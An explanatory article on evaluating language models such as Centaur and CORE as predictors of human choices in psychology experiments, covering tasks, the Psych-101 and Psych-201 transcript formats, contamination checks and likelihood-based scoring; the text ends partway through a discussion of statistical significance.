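# Testing whether language models predict human choices in psychology experiments

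## The question, the tasks and the models being compared

Cognitive psychologists study learning and decision-making with small, artificial tasks. A participant reads some instructions, then repeatedly presses a key and sees what happens, often for hundreds of rounds, or trials, while the experimenter records every choice. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Over the past few years, researchers have tested whether these models can predict participants' choices. They write an experiment out as text, stop just before a choice, and measure how much probability the model gives to the key the participant pressed next. They repeat this for every trial in the data. A model does well when it gives high probability to what people did, whether or not those choices were good.

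Nobody designed these language models to explain human decision-making, which is part of why it is interesting to test how well they predict people's choices. The best-known attempt to adapt one to predict human choices is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training an existing language model on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments.

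### The tasks

Much of the evidence comes from a few standard tasks. In a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, the participant repeatedly chooses between two machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Choosing the machine that looks better means giving up a chance to learn about the other.

In a three-trial bandit session, for example, a person might choose between machines A and B, each paying 1 or 0 per play. The person picks A and gets 1, picks A again and gets 0, then picks B. Predicting this session means assigning three probabilities: to A before any outcome, to A again after the 1, and to B after the 1 and the 0. We can't tell from the choices alone why the person switched. The 0 may have put them off, or they may have wanted to find out what B pays.

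Reversal learning adds a hidden change in the reward rates. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Woo, Balaji and Soltani, 2025) describes a version in which one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and at some point the two rates swap. Participants can detect the swap only from their wins and misses. Because even the better option misses one play in five, a single miss is weak evidence of a swap, and researchers are interested in how many misses a person tolerates before switching options.

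The horizon task also uses two slot machines, but the experimenter controls what the participant knows about them. As Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions...*, each game opens with four trials on which the participant must play the machine the experimenter names. In some games that means two plays of each machine, and in others three of one and one of the other. The participant then chooses freely, either once or six times. Someone with one choice left should take whichever machine looks better, because new information is no longer useful, whereas someone with six may gain by trying the less familiar one. The analysis therefore compares the first free choice in short and long games, when participants have had the same forced trials and differ only in how many choices remain. In long games, participants leaned more towards the machine they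 knew less about, and their choices were also more random.

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task to separate two ways of learning. On each trial, a first choice leads to one of two places, where a second choice may or may not earn a reward. Each first option leads to its usual place 70% of the time and to the other place otherwise. The chances of reward drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning. The original used Tibetan characters and coloured screens. Later versions keep the same structure but use spaceships that fly to planets, where aliens hand out treasure.

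Suppose a ship lands on the planet it rarely visits, and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who simply repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again. Psychologists call this model-free learning. Someone who keeps the routes in mind will take the other ship, because it usually flies to that planet. This is model-based learning, where the "model" is the person's own picture of the task. Daw and colleagues' seventeen participants, who each completed about 200 trials, did some of both, with a median weight of 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

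In category learning, the participant sorts objects into groups by an unstated rule and is told the right answer after each attempt. *Centaur*, the preprint of the Centaur paper (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reproduces part of one such session, with shapes that are big or small, black or white, and square or triangular. Size alone decided the category, with big objects in K and small ones in E. From the sixth object to the sixteenth, the participant gave eleven wrong answers in a row, calling every big object E and every small one K despite being corrected each time. After that, the answers were mostly right. A model that worked out the rule early and predicted correct answers from then on would have predicted those eleven answers very badly.

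The last task, choosing between gambles, needs no learning. The participant reads two lotteries and picks one. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, one lottery offers an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing, and the other offers 3 points for certain. The participant took the certain 3 points, although the risky lottery is worth 3.2 points on average. Because there is no feedback, such trials are close to independent of one another, although a person's earlier picks still give some information about how cautious that person is.

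### The models

Psychologists have their own tool for predicting choices, the cognitive model, which is a small set of equations that describes how people choose in a given task. Peters (2025), in *Large-scale models*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, says these models are attractive because they have few parameters (numbers that the researcher fits to data), people can interpret them, and modest amounts of data from simple experiments are enough to fit them.

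The learning model that Woo and colleagues use for reversal learning is typical. It keeps an estimated value for each of the two options, starting at 0.5. After each play, the estimate for the chosen option moves part of the way towards the outcome, and a fitted number called the learning rate sets how far. A second fitted number sets how closely choices follow the difference between the two estimates.

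In the three-trial session, the miss on A lowers A's estimate by more than the win raised it, because the estimate is already high when the miss comes. A therefore ends below B, which has stayed at 0.5, so the model leans towards B on the third trial, as the person did, for any learning rate above zero. The person may have chosen B out of curiosity, which these equations don't include.

However, each of these models applies only to a narrow range of tasks. A model of learning from wins and misses can't predict how people choose between two lotteries with stated odds. For that, psychologists use prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities but not how they learn.

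A language model can do both tasks because it accepts any text as input. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which add up to 1, for the next token. A chatbot writes its reply by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Testing a model against human choices requires only the probabilities.

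For the third trial of the bandit session, a researcher gives the model the instructions, the lines recording a win and then a miss on A, and the opening words of the next line, "You press". The person chose B on this trial, so if the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the token A and 0.4 to the token B, it has given 0.4 to the person's actual choice. If there had been a fourth trial, the researcher would have added the person's choice of B and its outcome to the text before asking for another prediction, even though the model had given A the higher probability.

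Language models differ in how their developers train them after the first stage. Peters outlines the stages for Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, using the 70-billion-parameter version from which Centaur was developed. Meta first trained the model only to predict the next token, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. It then trained the model on example responses, and after that with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer.

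A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Post-training is any further training to make it useful. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, distinguish three kinds: instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests; training for step-by-step reasoning towards correct answers; and training to process images. A developer who wants a helpful assistant has good reason to train away the sort of behaviour the category learner showed over those eleven objects. This is a reason to expect base and post-trained models to differ on this test, and to check which kind a study used.

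Fine-tuning on human choices continues next-token training on written-out experiments, but counts the model's errors only where a participant responded. The instructions and feedback serve only as context. This is technically post-training too, since it starts from a model that has already learned from text, but its target is whatever the participant pressed, including mistakes. For Centaur, Binz and colleagues left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the original number. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated this fine-tuning with fourteen smaller models, the smallest of which has 135 million parameters.

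*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, which reads the same kind of text without using a language model and has learned only from experiments. Binz and Schulz built it from established ideas about memory and learning and fitted it to the choices from 137 experiments at once. It can therefore be applied as broadly as a language model, but it has none of the general knowledge that a language model gets from its training text.

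### What people want the predictions for

Binz and colleagues suggest using such models to anticipate how a population will respond to a policy before a government introduces it, and to design better courses by modelling how students learn. For uses like these, it does not matter much how a model makes its predictions, as long as they are accurate for people, and preferably situations, not included in its training. As Peters points out, new participants in a familiar experiment come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a model may only be mimicking that distribution. New tasks are a harder test and closer to what a policymaker would need.

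Experimenters also want to use models in place of participants when planning a study. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find out which designs produce the largest effects and how many participants a study needs. Because no real participant's earlier choices are available at that stage, the model has to generate the whole session, and each choice it makes affects the information it gets next. A model that accurately predicts people's choices one trial at a time may not do this well. For example, Daw and colleagues' participants tended to repeat their previous first choice whether or not it had been rewarded. A rule that always predicts a repeat would therefore be right more often than not in their data, but if it did the task by itself, it would press the same key throughout. Researchers therefore need to run a model through complete sessions and compare its behaviour with people's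 before using it in place of participants.

The most ambitious aim is to explain the mind. Allen Newell, one of the founders of cognitive science, argued in 1990 that psychology needed unified theories, each covering the full range of human thought, to connect its growing number of separate findings. Centaur's developers present it as a first step towards such a theory because this single model predicts behaviour across very many tasks.

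Oh and Gobet take a more modest view of models of this type, including their own. They think these models are not theories of cognition, because they propose no mechanism that produces choices. They see them instead as a way to estimate how predictable people are in a given task, and so how much a real theory still has to explain. Binz has since moved some way toward this view. A little over a year after Centaur appeared, Binz and Schulz class it as a black box and call a good fit to choices "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of human cognition.

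The horizon task shows why that caution is needed. Feng and colleagues wanted to know why people choose more randomly when they have more choices still to make. In their model, a change in any one of four parameters could produce the extra randomness, including the amount of evidence a person waits for before deciding and how strongly the difference in rewards drives the decision. All four changes gave identical choice curves, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them. Response times could distinguish them, and indicated that the extra randomness came mainly from a weaker influence of the rewards.

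## Turning an experiment into text

A language model can predict a choice only if the choice is written as text. Researchers therefore rewrite each participant's session as a transcript, with the instructions, stimuli, choices and feedback in their original order. The transcript below shows the three-trial bandit session, assuming that machine B gave a reward of 1 on the last trial. It follows the style of Psych-101, the collection of transcripts on which Binz and colleagues trained Centaur.

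```
You will play two slot machines, labelled A and B, three times in all.
Press A or B to play that machine.
Each play pays either 1 point or 0 points.
Collect as many points as you can.
```

You press <<A>> and get 1 point.
You press <<A>> and get 0 points.
You press <<B>> and get 1 point.
```

The text begins with the instructions. Binz and colleagues kept these as close as possible to the original study's and simplified them where they thought it appropriate. The trials of the whole session follow, one per line. In the bandit task, the player sees only the two machines, so each line is short, with the choice in double angle brackets and then the payout. In the category-learning task, each line opens with the stimulus, such as "You see a small black triangle", and ends with the correct category.

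The brackets mark the parts of the transcript that count towards the score. A language model computes probabilities at every position in a text, so one pass through the transcript yields all three predictions. The final payout doesn't affect them because it comes after the last choice.

### What goes into a transcript

A transcript should contain exactly what the participant knew at each point. In an ordinary bandit task, participants learn only what their chosen machine paid. Some experiments also show what the other machine would have paid, and for these Binz and colleagues add a sentence such as "You would have gotten 1.0 points had you chosen option L instead." Adding that sentence to the transcript of an ordinary bandit task would give the model information the participant never had, while omitting it when participants did see the other payout would hide a likely reason for their next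 choice.

The text given to the model contains everything that has happened so far in the experiment, whereas a participant has to remember it. In the digit-span task, people see a row of digits and then type it from memory. One participant in Psych-101 saw 8, 1, 4, 8, 4, 9 and typed 8, 1, 4, 8, 8, 1. The row is still in the text when the model predicts each key, so a model that copied it would predict the first four keys correctly and the last two incorrectly. To do better, it has to account for where in the row people's memory tends to fail.

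*Psych-201*, the public repository through which researchers contributed to the successor of Psych-101, asks contributors to choose the names of the keys at random for each participant. If the left-hand machine were better for everybody and always had the name J, a model fine-tuned on some of the participants could learn that people end up on J, and predict J for the others without using their payouts. Random names prevent this, but they also remove some real information. If many people favour the left-hand key, a model can't learn that habit from some participants and apply it to others unless the text also gives the position of each key.

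A key's name is usually a single letter, so that one token stands for one choice and the researcher can read its probability directly from the model's output. Typed answers span several tokens. In one Psych-101 memory experiment, participants studied pairs of words and later typed the missing word, and the transcript keeps misspellings such as "ARIGCULTURE". For these answers, Binz and colleagues combine all the token probabilities into one figure for the whole response.

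Badly placed brackets can make a task trivial. In the go/no-go task, people should press X when they see one colour and hold back when they see the other, and psychologists want to know how often they fail to hold back. Binz and colleagues put brackets only around the presses. When a person held back, the transcript has the words "press nothing" without brackets, so the model never has to predict it. An opening bracket therefore always means that the person pressed a key, and X is the only key. In the 2024 preprint, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's negative log-likelihood on this task was 0.0000. This error score is 0 when a model is certain of every actual response. Centaur had evidently learned the format, but the score doesn't measure whether it can predict when people fail to hold back.

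Each Psych-101 transcript covers a participant's complete session, up to a limit of about 32,768 tokens. The collection contains 253,597,411 tokens, or about 4,200 per participant and 24 per choice. An average session uses about an eighth of the limit, but long experiments can reach it, since it holds roughly 1,400 choices of average length. If a researcher drops early trials to make a session fit, the model doesn't see feedback that the participant saw and may still be acting on.

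### Psych-101 and Psych-201

Psych-101 covers 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues converted the experiments into text by hand. They looked for studies that had public data on every trial, could be put into words without losing much information, and together covered a broad range of psychology. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making. The participants come largely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and the transcripts include little information about each one.

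The number of choices varies widely between experiments. The largest experiment, in which participants see three objects and pick the odd one out, has 2,611,240 choices, about a quarter of the collection. The category-learning experiment with the big and small shapes has 29,776. In an average over all choices, the odd-one-out experiment would count almost ninety times as much as the category-learning one.

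Psych-201 extends Psych-101 with experiments that researchers submitted after Binz and colleagues put out a call on social media. Researchers sent in their own experiments as transcripts, along with the program that generated them from the raw data, and the organisers gave each submission a light review for obvious errors. Psych-201 has 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses, about 3.5 times as many people as Psych-101 and 2.4 times as many responses. The organisers' target, given in the repository, was 100 million choices from nearly a million people.

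The additions widen the range of tasks to include economic games, moral dilemmas and judgements about language. In one language experiment, participants decide whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. Psych-201 also includes studies of children and studies that compare countries. It records participants' details, such as age, nationality, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers, where the original researchers had them. Contributors could also supply response times. The participant details and response times are in separate fields from the transcript, so a researcher can test a model with or without them.

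In October 2026, Binz and Schulz trained CORE on a new version of these transcripts, written by AI agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, converted each experiment, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked the results. Binz and Schulz did not shorten any transcripts. They replaced the double angle brackets with longer tags that label the enclosed text as a human response, and kept these tags only around button presses. Typed words, numbers and other answers remain in the text as context, but the model doesn't have to predict them. They left out sessions without any button presses. This leaves 137 experiments with 7,634,315 choices, less than a third of the responses in the original Psych-201.

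They also added 26 tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each key from A to Z, so that a button press is always a single token, distinct from the same letter in ordinary text.

Automatic conversion makes it much easier to put hundreds of experiments into a consistent style, and to convert them again when somebody finds a better style. However, a language model that has read the original article might reveal something the participants did not know. For example, its instructions for a reversal-learning task might mention that the reward rates will swap. A check by a second model should catch some of these mistakes, but Binz and Schulz do not report how many it found.

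The new tags also complicate comparisons between models. Centaur was trained on hand-written transcripts with double angle brackets, while CORE was trained on transcripts with the new tags. If a researcher tests Centaur on the new transcripts without adapting them, some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar format rather than an inability to predict people's choices.

### How much the format matters

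Researchers have published few direct tests of this. The one in the Psych-201 paper concerns the chat template, a fixed wrapper of special markers that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. Developers post-train models on text in this wrapper, so these models might do badly on transcripts simply because transcripts lack it.

Binz and colleagues ran instruction-tuned models from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) with and without their chat templates. All three predicted human choices less well with the template, and Qwen3 lost the most. The lack of a template therefore probably doesn't explain why post-trained models fit human choices worse. They used bare text for their main results because it gave every model its best score. They don't explain why the template hurts, but it may prompt the model to give the right answer, as an assistant would, when the task is to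 continue a record of what somebody did.

This check varied only the wrapper, so it doesn't show how much a score would change if someone reworded the instructions, used different brackets or described the stimuli differently. Some researchers have removed the instructions altogether as a control to test whether a model uses them at all.

Binz and Schulz tested a different part of the format, the tokens, which are the units the software divides text into. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of common words and word fragments by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs together most often. CORE instead uses phonemes, the sounds that make up speech, so "press" becomes four tokens. Binz and Schulz chose phonemes because some established models of speech perception use them. To see whether this choice mattered, they trained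 a second version of CORE with byte-pair tokens.

The byte-pair version fitted its training data better than the phoneme version, with a total negative log-likelihood of 2,904,051 against 3,066,566. But it did worse on sessions left out of training, where its total was 7,014 higher than the phoneme version's 262,572, or nearly 3% (about 0.012 per choice).

A model that does better on its training data and worse on new data has usually learned details that don't generalise, and the byte-pair version had far more learned numbers with which to do so. CORE learns 128 numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The phoneme version has 87 tokens and so needs 11,136 numbers, while the byte-pair version has 13,672 tokens and needs 1,750,016, almost four times as many as the entire phoneme version of CORE contains. The phoneme version's advantage may therefore come from its small vocabulary and have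 little to do with sound. Training a third version on single letters, which also give a small vocabulary, would help to separate the two explanations, but Binz and Schulz did not include one.

The result also does not carry over directly to models such as Centaur, which is based on Llama. Llama had already learned its tokens from trillions of words before it was trained on any experiments, so it depended much less on psychology data to learn them.

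### Checking for memorised experiments

Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which may include the experiments later used to test them. A model that had memorised a dataset could predict the choices in it without having learned anything general about people. Researchers call this problem contamination, and Binz and colleagues checked Psych-101 for it with a method called LogProber.

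The method keeps a running total, through a text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative and the total falls. In unfamiliar text it keeps falling, because the model gives most tokens a probability noticeably below 1. In memorised text, the model may give low probabilities to the first few tokens, but after that it gives each one a probability close to 1, which has a logarithm close to 0. The total therefore drops at the start and then stays almost flat.

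LogProber fits this curve to the running total:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here x is the position in the text, A is the depth at which the curve levels off, and B determines how quickly it gets there. The curve completes half its drop at x = ln 2 / B. A high B is a sign that the model has memorised the text. Binz and colleagues treated a log B of 1 or more as possible contamination and found no evidence of it in any of the Psych-101 experiments.

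Binz and colleagues tested for memorisation only on the text before the first human choice, which is mostly instructions. The result is therefore evidence that the model had not memorised these opening passages word for word. Such memorisation was already unlikely because they wrote the transcripts themselves, although they stayed close to the original instructions, which are sometimes in print.

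This test would miss other forms of contamination. All the original data were public, so a model could have been trained on a spreadsheet of the choices without ever seeing the instructions in this wording. More likely, Llama's training data included descriptions of the findings. For instance, articles and textbooks describe people's preference for a sure gain over a slightly better gamble, and a model that has learned about this preference will tend to predict the certain 3 points in the lottery example from the previous section.

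Whether that is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The extra knowledge can help someone who needs good predictions about familiar kinds of choices. But someone who claims that a model can predict the results of a new experiment has to consider that the experiment may be new only to the fine-tuning data, and that psychologists may have been writing about its results for decades.

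The result also applies only to the model that Binz and colleagues tested. They have since made the Psych-101 training transcripts freely available online, restricting access only to the test participants' transcripts. Developers may have trained later models on the public transcripts, which come from the same experiments as the test transcripts and contain the same instructions. Researchers would have to repeat the test for every new model. The Psych-201 paper covers several more recent models but reports no such test, so part of any rise in scores between model generations could come from exposure to the data.

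### What text leaves out

The most obvious loss in converting an experiment to text is the pictures. In the original odd-one-out experiment, participants compared photographs of objects, but the transcript gives only the objects' names. In one trial, the options were a comic book, a playing card and an organ, and the participant picked the organ. The photograph would have shown whether this was a musical instrument or a body part, as well as colours and shapes that may have influenced which objects people saw as similar.

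Describing a picture in words can also make a task easier. "You see a big black square" gives the model only the three features that the category rules use, whereas participants had to work out which features of the shapes mattered. Psych-201 includes experiments in which people judge which of two things is brighter. A transcript that gave the brightness of each as a number would turn a difficult perceptual judgement into a comparison of two numbers.

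Most transcripts also leave out timing. The go/no-go task is an exception. Its transcripts give the response time after each press, as in "753.0ms", but the model doesn't have to predict these times. Response times are often what psychologists most want to know. In the serial reaction time task, which is also part of Psych-101, people press the key that matches a signal, and they show learning by getting faster as they pick up the order of the signals. The keys they press are much less informative. Feng and colleagues also used response times to choose between explanations that predicted identical choices in the horizon task. Hand and eye movements before a choice are missing as well.

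These losses influence which experiments get into the collections. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their format is biased against experiments that can't be expressed in language, and they want to move to one that includes other kinds of material, such as images. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) wanted to test Centaur on studies of how well programmers understand code, and followed the Psych-101 format. They rejected 14 of the 33 studies with linked data as unsuitable. Some relied on diagrams, others asked for long written answers, and others were too long for the model to read in one go.

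They lost another ten studies because they couldn't get the data or because the data lacked something a transcript needs, such as the order in which participants saw the tasks. That left nine. Computer code is already text, so this should be one of the easier fields to convert, and studies of vision or movement would presumably be harder. Centaur's average over Psych-101 therefore comes from experiments that lose little when written as text, and it is a poor guide to how well the model would predict people in experiments that lose more.

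## Scoring a model on each choice

The model assigns a probability to each choice the participant made in a transcript. To compare models, researchers combine these probabilities into a single score, usually the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

In the earlier three-trial bandit session, the person chose A, then A, then B. Suppose a model gave these choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The even split on the first trial makes sense because nothing yet distinguishes the machines. After the win on A, the model gave A a probability of 0.8, and the person chose it again. After the miss, the model still gave A a probability of 0.7, but the person switched to B.

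### From three probabilities to one score

The probability that the model gave to the whole sequence of choices is the product of the three numbers:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12

Multiplying is correct here even though each choice depends on what came before, because each probability already takes the earlier choices and payouts into account. With c for a choice and o for its outcome, the product is

P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁, o₁) × P(c₃ | c₁, o₁, c₂, o₂)

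where the bar means "given". The outcomes have probabilities too, but these depend only on the slot machines. They would be the same for every model and cancel out in any comparison, so researchers leave them out.

Statisticians call this product the likelihood. Assigning each option a probability of 0.5 on every trial would give the session a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so our model did slightly worse than chance.

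Products like this soon become too small to work with. If a model gives each of 200 choices a probability of 0.64, the product starts with 38 zeros after the decimal point. Researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead, which ranks models in the same order. They then flip the sign to make the score positive.

| Trial | Person's choice | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
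| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 3 | B | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| Average | | | 0.707 |

For T choices, the formula is

NLL = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave a probability of 1 to every choice people made would score 0. A coin flip between two options scores ln 2, or 0.693, on every trial. The model scores 0.707, slightly worse than chance.

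Psychologists used this method to fit their own learning models to choices, one trial at a time, before it was applied to language models. *Trial-by-trial data analysis using computational models*, a tutorial chapter, presents it as an application of general statistical techniques. Fine-tuning on human choices minimises this score, so the score measures what Centaur's developers trained the model to do.

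An NLL is easier to understand when converted back to a probability by taking exp(−NLL). For the example, exp(−0.707) is 0.49, which is the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Centaur's average NLL on held-out participants in Psych-101 was 0.44, so it typically gave a probability of about exp(−0.44) = 0.64 to what the person did. This does not mean that it was right 64% of the time. The ordinary average of the probabilities would also be higher than the geometric mean. In the example it is 0.53, which would put the model above chance.

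The geometric mean is lower because confident errors reduce it more. If the model had given B a probability of only 0.01 on the third trial, that trial's score would have been 4.605, and the session average would have risen from 0.707 to 1.84. A probability of 0 would make the average infinite, however good the other predictions were.

A model that always puts 0.99 on one of two options scores 0.68 better than a coin flip each time it is right and 3.91 worse each time it is wrong. It needs nearly six correct predictions to offset one mistake, so if it is right 85% of the time, it still scores slightly worse than the coin flip. A model that gave the same options a probability of 0.85 would score 0.42 on average, compared with 0.69 for the coin flip (lower is better).

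### Which probability to read

A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, most of which is irrelevant to a slot machine. Suppose that on the third trial the model actually gave 0.63 to A, 0.27 to B and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens, such as a lower-case "a". Using the probability of B directly gives a loss of −ln 0.27, or 1.309. Counting only the allowed answers raises the probability of B to 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30, which gives a loss of 1.204. The difference is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If the model gave 0.10 to other tokens on every trial, using the probabilities directly would raise the session's average loss from 0.707 to 0.812.

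Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, a critique of Centaur, scored language models over the full vocabulary and cognitive models over only the allowed answers. This slightly favours the cognitive models, which have no other words to choose from. Scoring over the full vocabulary does describe what a language model would produce by itself, but it also lets a base model improve through fine-tuning just by learning that only machine names appear between the brackets. A language model's scores over the full vocabulary and over the allowed answers come from the same output, so a researcher can report both and see how much of an improvement comes from learning which answers are allowed.

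This problem is much more limited in CORE because Binz and Schulz gave it an output layer that covers only the 26 keys. It can still put probability on keys that the task doesn't use.

Typed answers have no short list of allowed responses, and many of them take up several tokens. Suppose a participant types 54, and the model gives the 5 a probability of 0.2 and then the 4 a probability of 0.25. The whole answer has a probability of 0.05 and an NLL of 3.00, the sum of the two tokens' NLLs. Binz and colleagues add up the NLLs within each response in this way and then average over responses. If they averaged over tokens, the same answer would score 1.50 and look easier to predict only because it was split into two tokens.

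Researchers also have to decide which trials to score. In the horizon task, each game starts with four forced presses, which a model can predict almost perfectly by reading the instruction. In a game with one free choice, if each forced press scored 0 and the free choice scored 0.60, the average would be 0.12, although only the 0.60 reflects how well the model predicts what people choose. Namazova and colleagues therefore scored only the free choices and left the forced ones in the text as context.

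### Measuring against chance

Guessing evenly among k options gives an NLL of ln k, which is 0.693 for two options, 1.099 for three and 1.386 for four. An NLL of 0.70 is therefore slightly worse than chance with two options but much better than chance with four.

Pseudo-R² puts such scores on a common scale:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (model's NLL / chance NLL)

Pseudo-R² is the share of the chance-level NLL that the model removes. It is 0 for a model at chance, 1 for a model that gave probability 1 to every choice people made, and negative for a model worse than chance. Our invented model gets 1 − 0.707/0.693, or −0.02. The name comes from the R² of regression analysis, but pseudo-R² is not a share of variance.

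The Centaur preprint by Binz and colleagues lists NLLs for each kind of experiment. For three of them, the other columns follow from the number of options:

| Task | Options | Chance NLL | Centaur's NLL | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.28 |
| Odd-one-out | 3 | 1.099 | 0.807 | 0.27 |
| Drifting four-armed bandit | 4 | 1.386 | 0.703 | 0.49 |

Centaur's raw NLL is lowest on the two-step task. But it improves on chance by much more on the four-armed bandit, where people choose among four slot machines whose payouts change over time.

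Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 1.139 on the odd-one-out task, slightly worse than an even guess among the three objects. It may have been too confident about which object people would pick, or it may have put some of its probability on tokens that weren't options. We can't tell which from the score alone.

Chance is also a very weak baseline in some tasks. In the balloon task, participants pump up a balloon, earning more with each pump, until they stop or it bursts. Most responses are pumps, so a model can do well by predicting another pump every time. Centaur's NLL of 0.059 gives a pseudo-R² of 0.91, but the simple statistical model that Binz and colleagues used for comparison had an NLL of 0.092, which gives 0.87. When people strongly favour one response, a better baseline is a model based only on how often people give each response.

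Oh and Gobet use the same idea to measure how much worse a model predicts when they remove part of the transcript. They divide the model's improvement over ln k on the reduced transcript by its improvement on the full one. This equals the ratio of the two pseudo-R² values because the chance level cancels.

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable even after correcting for chance. People are more predictable in some tasks than in others, so the noise ceiling, the limit that human randomness sets on any score, varies between datasets. Studies may also differ in how they read predictions out of the model and in which trials they count.

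Comparing average scores from different test sets can be misleading. Centaur averaged 0.44 on Psych-101, and CORE also averaged 0.44 per choice on its held-out sessions (a total of 262,572 over 597,873 choices). But on CORE's test set, Centaur scored 0.65. On Psych-201 as a whole, Binz and colleagues found that the best model was Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-72B, with an average of 1.557. That is more than three times Centaur's 0.44 on Psych-101, but Psych-201 includes tasks such as free word association, where people can type any word and even a very good model would score badly.

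### Accuracy and correlation

The simplest alternative to NLL is accuracy, the share of trials on which the person chose the option the model rated most likely. It is easy to understand and has no infinite penalties, but it ignores how confident the model was.

Suppose 70% of people take the certain 3 points in the lottery example. Models that give this option probabilities of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 all have an accuracy of 70%, but their NLLs are 0.685, 0.611 and 1.389. In general, NLL is lowest when the model's probability for each option matches how often people chose it. NLL therefore rewards a model for reproducing how variable people's choices are, while accuracy rewards it only for finding the most common choice.

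Using NLL and accuracy together can help explain why a model predicts choices poorly. Binz and colleagues wanted to know why post-trained models predicted the choices in Psych-201 worse than base models did. One possible reason was that post-training makes a model's output more deterministic. If that were the only reason, the model would put too much probability on the option it already ranked first, so NLL would get worse but accuracy would stay the same or improve. They computed accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of options, and post-trained models did worse on that too. Overconfidence therefore can't be the only reason, since the post-trained models' most probable option also matched the human choice less often.

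Another common method is to average many people's choices in each situation and correlate these averages with a model's predictions. This can hide large errors. Suppose that in three lottery problems, 50%, 60% and 70% of people take the safe option, and a model predicts 10%, 50% and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the predictions rise linearly with the data. But the predictions are far too extreme, and the model's average NLL is 0.887, much worse than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

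Averages also hide differences between people. If half the participants always press A and the other half always press B, the average is 50% on every trial. A model that always predicts 50% would match these averages exactly, but its NLL would stay at 0.693. If a model used each person's earlier presses, its NLL would be close to 0 after a few trials.

Correlation remains popular in parts of cognitive science. In *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked at 15 recent journal papers that used ACT-R, a long-established computer framework for modelling the mind. None of the papers evaluated its models by likelihood, and the most common measures were correlation and mean squared error.

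Stocco and colleagues give several reasons to switch from squared error to likelihood. Likelihood does not depend on the units of the data, so a researcher can combine choices and response times in a single score. It can also allow for some observations being noisier than others, whereas squared error gives every point the same weight. In their example, the last of four points from a rising curve is the noisiest. Minimising squared error bends the fitted curve towards that point, while maximising likelihood keeps it close to the three more reliable ones. AIC and BIC, the standard criteria for comparing models with different numbers of parameters, are also defined in terms of likelihood.

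### Averaging over experiments

A benchmark that covers many experiments needs a rule for how much each one counts. Binz and colleagues average over all responses, so each experiment counts in proportion to its number of choices, and the odd-one-out experiment counts the most.

If every row of the preprint's table counts equally instead, Centaur's average NLL is 0.73, not 0.44. But experiments with many possible responses have high NLLs, which inflate this average. The aversive-learning experiment scores 4.07, about the same as guessing evenly among 59 options, and removing it lowers the average to 0.64. Removing every row without a cognitive model for comparison, including that one, lowers it to 0.52. Oh and Gobet average in much the same way, over 38 tasks that have a cognitive model, and their reproduction of Centaur also scores 0.52.

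The same model can score 0.44, 0.52 or 0.73 on held-out participants, depending only on how researchers average and which experiments they include. A reader who sees 0.52 in one paper and 0.44 in another could mistake the difference for a failed reproduction. Averaging also affects the differences between models. Fine-tuning improved Llama's NLL by 0.14 when every choice counted equally, and by 0.20 when every row did.

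One solution is to compute pseudo-R² within each experiment and then average, so that an experiment's weight doesn't depend on its number of choices or options. Another is to count the studies in which each model does better. Binz and Schulz report that CORE had a lower NLL than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, as well as a lower total NLL. This count ignores the size of each advantage, but it shows whether a few large studies produced the overall result. Binz and Schulz also limited the test set to 100 sessions per study, which stops studies with thousands of participants from dominating, though studies with long sessions still count for more.

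### How much a difference means

In the Centaur paper, Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama on 992,867 held-out choices and reported t(1,985,732) = −144.22. Here t is the difference between the two models' average scores divided by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary from sample to sample. A t beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as statistically significant.

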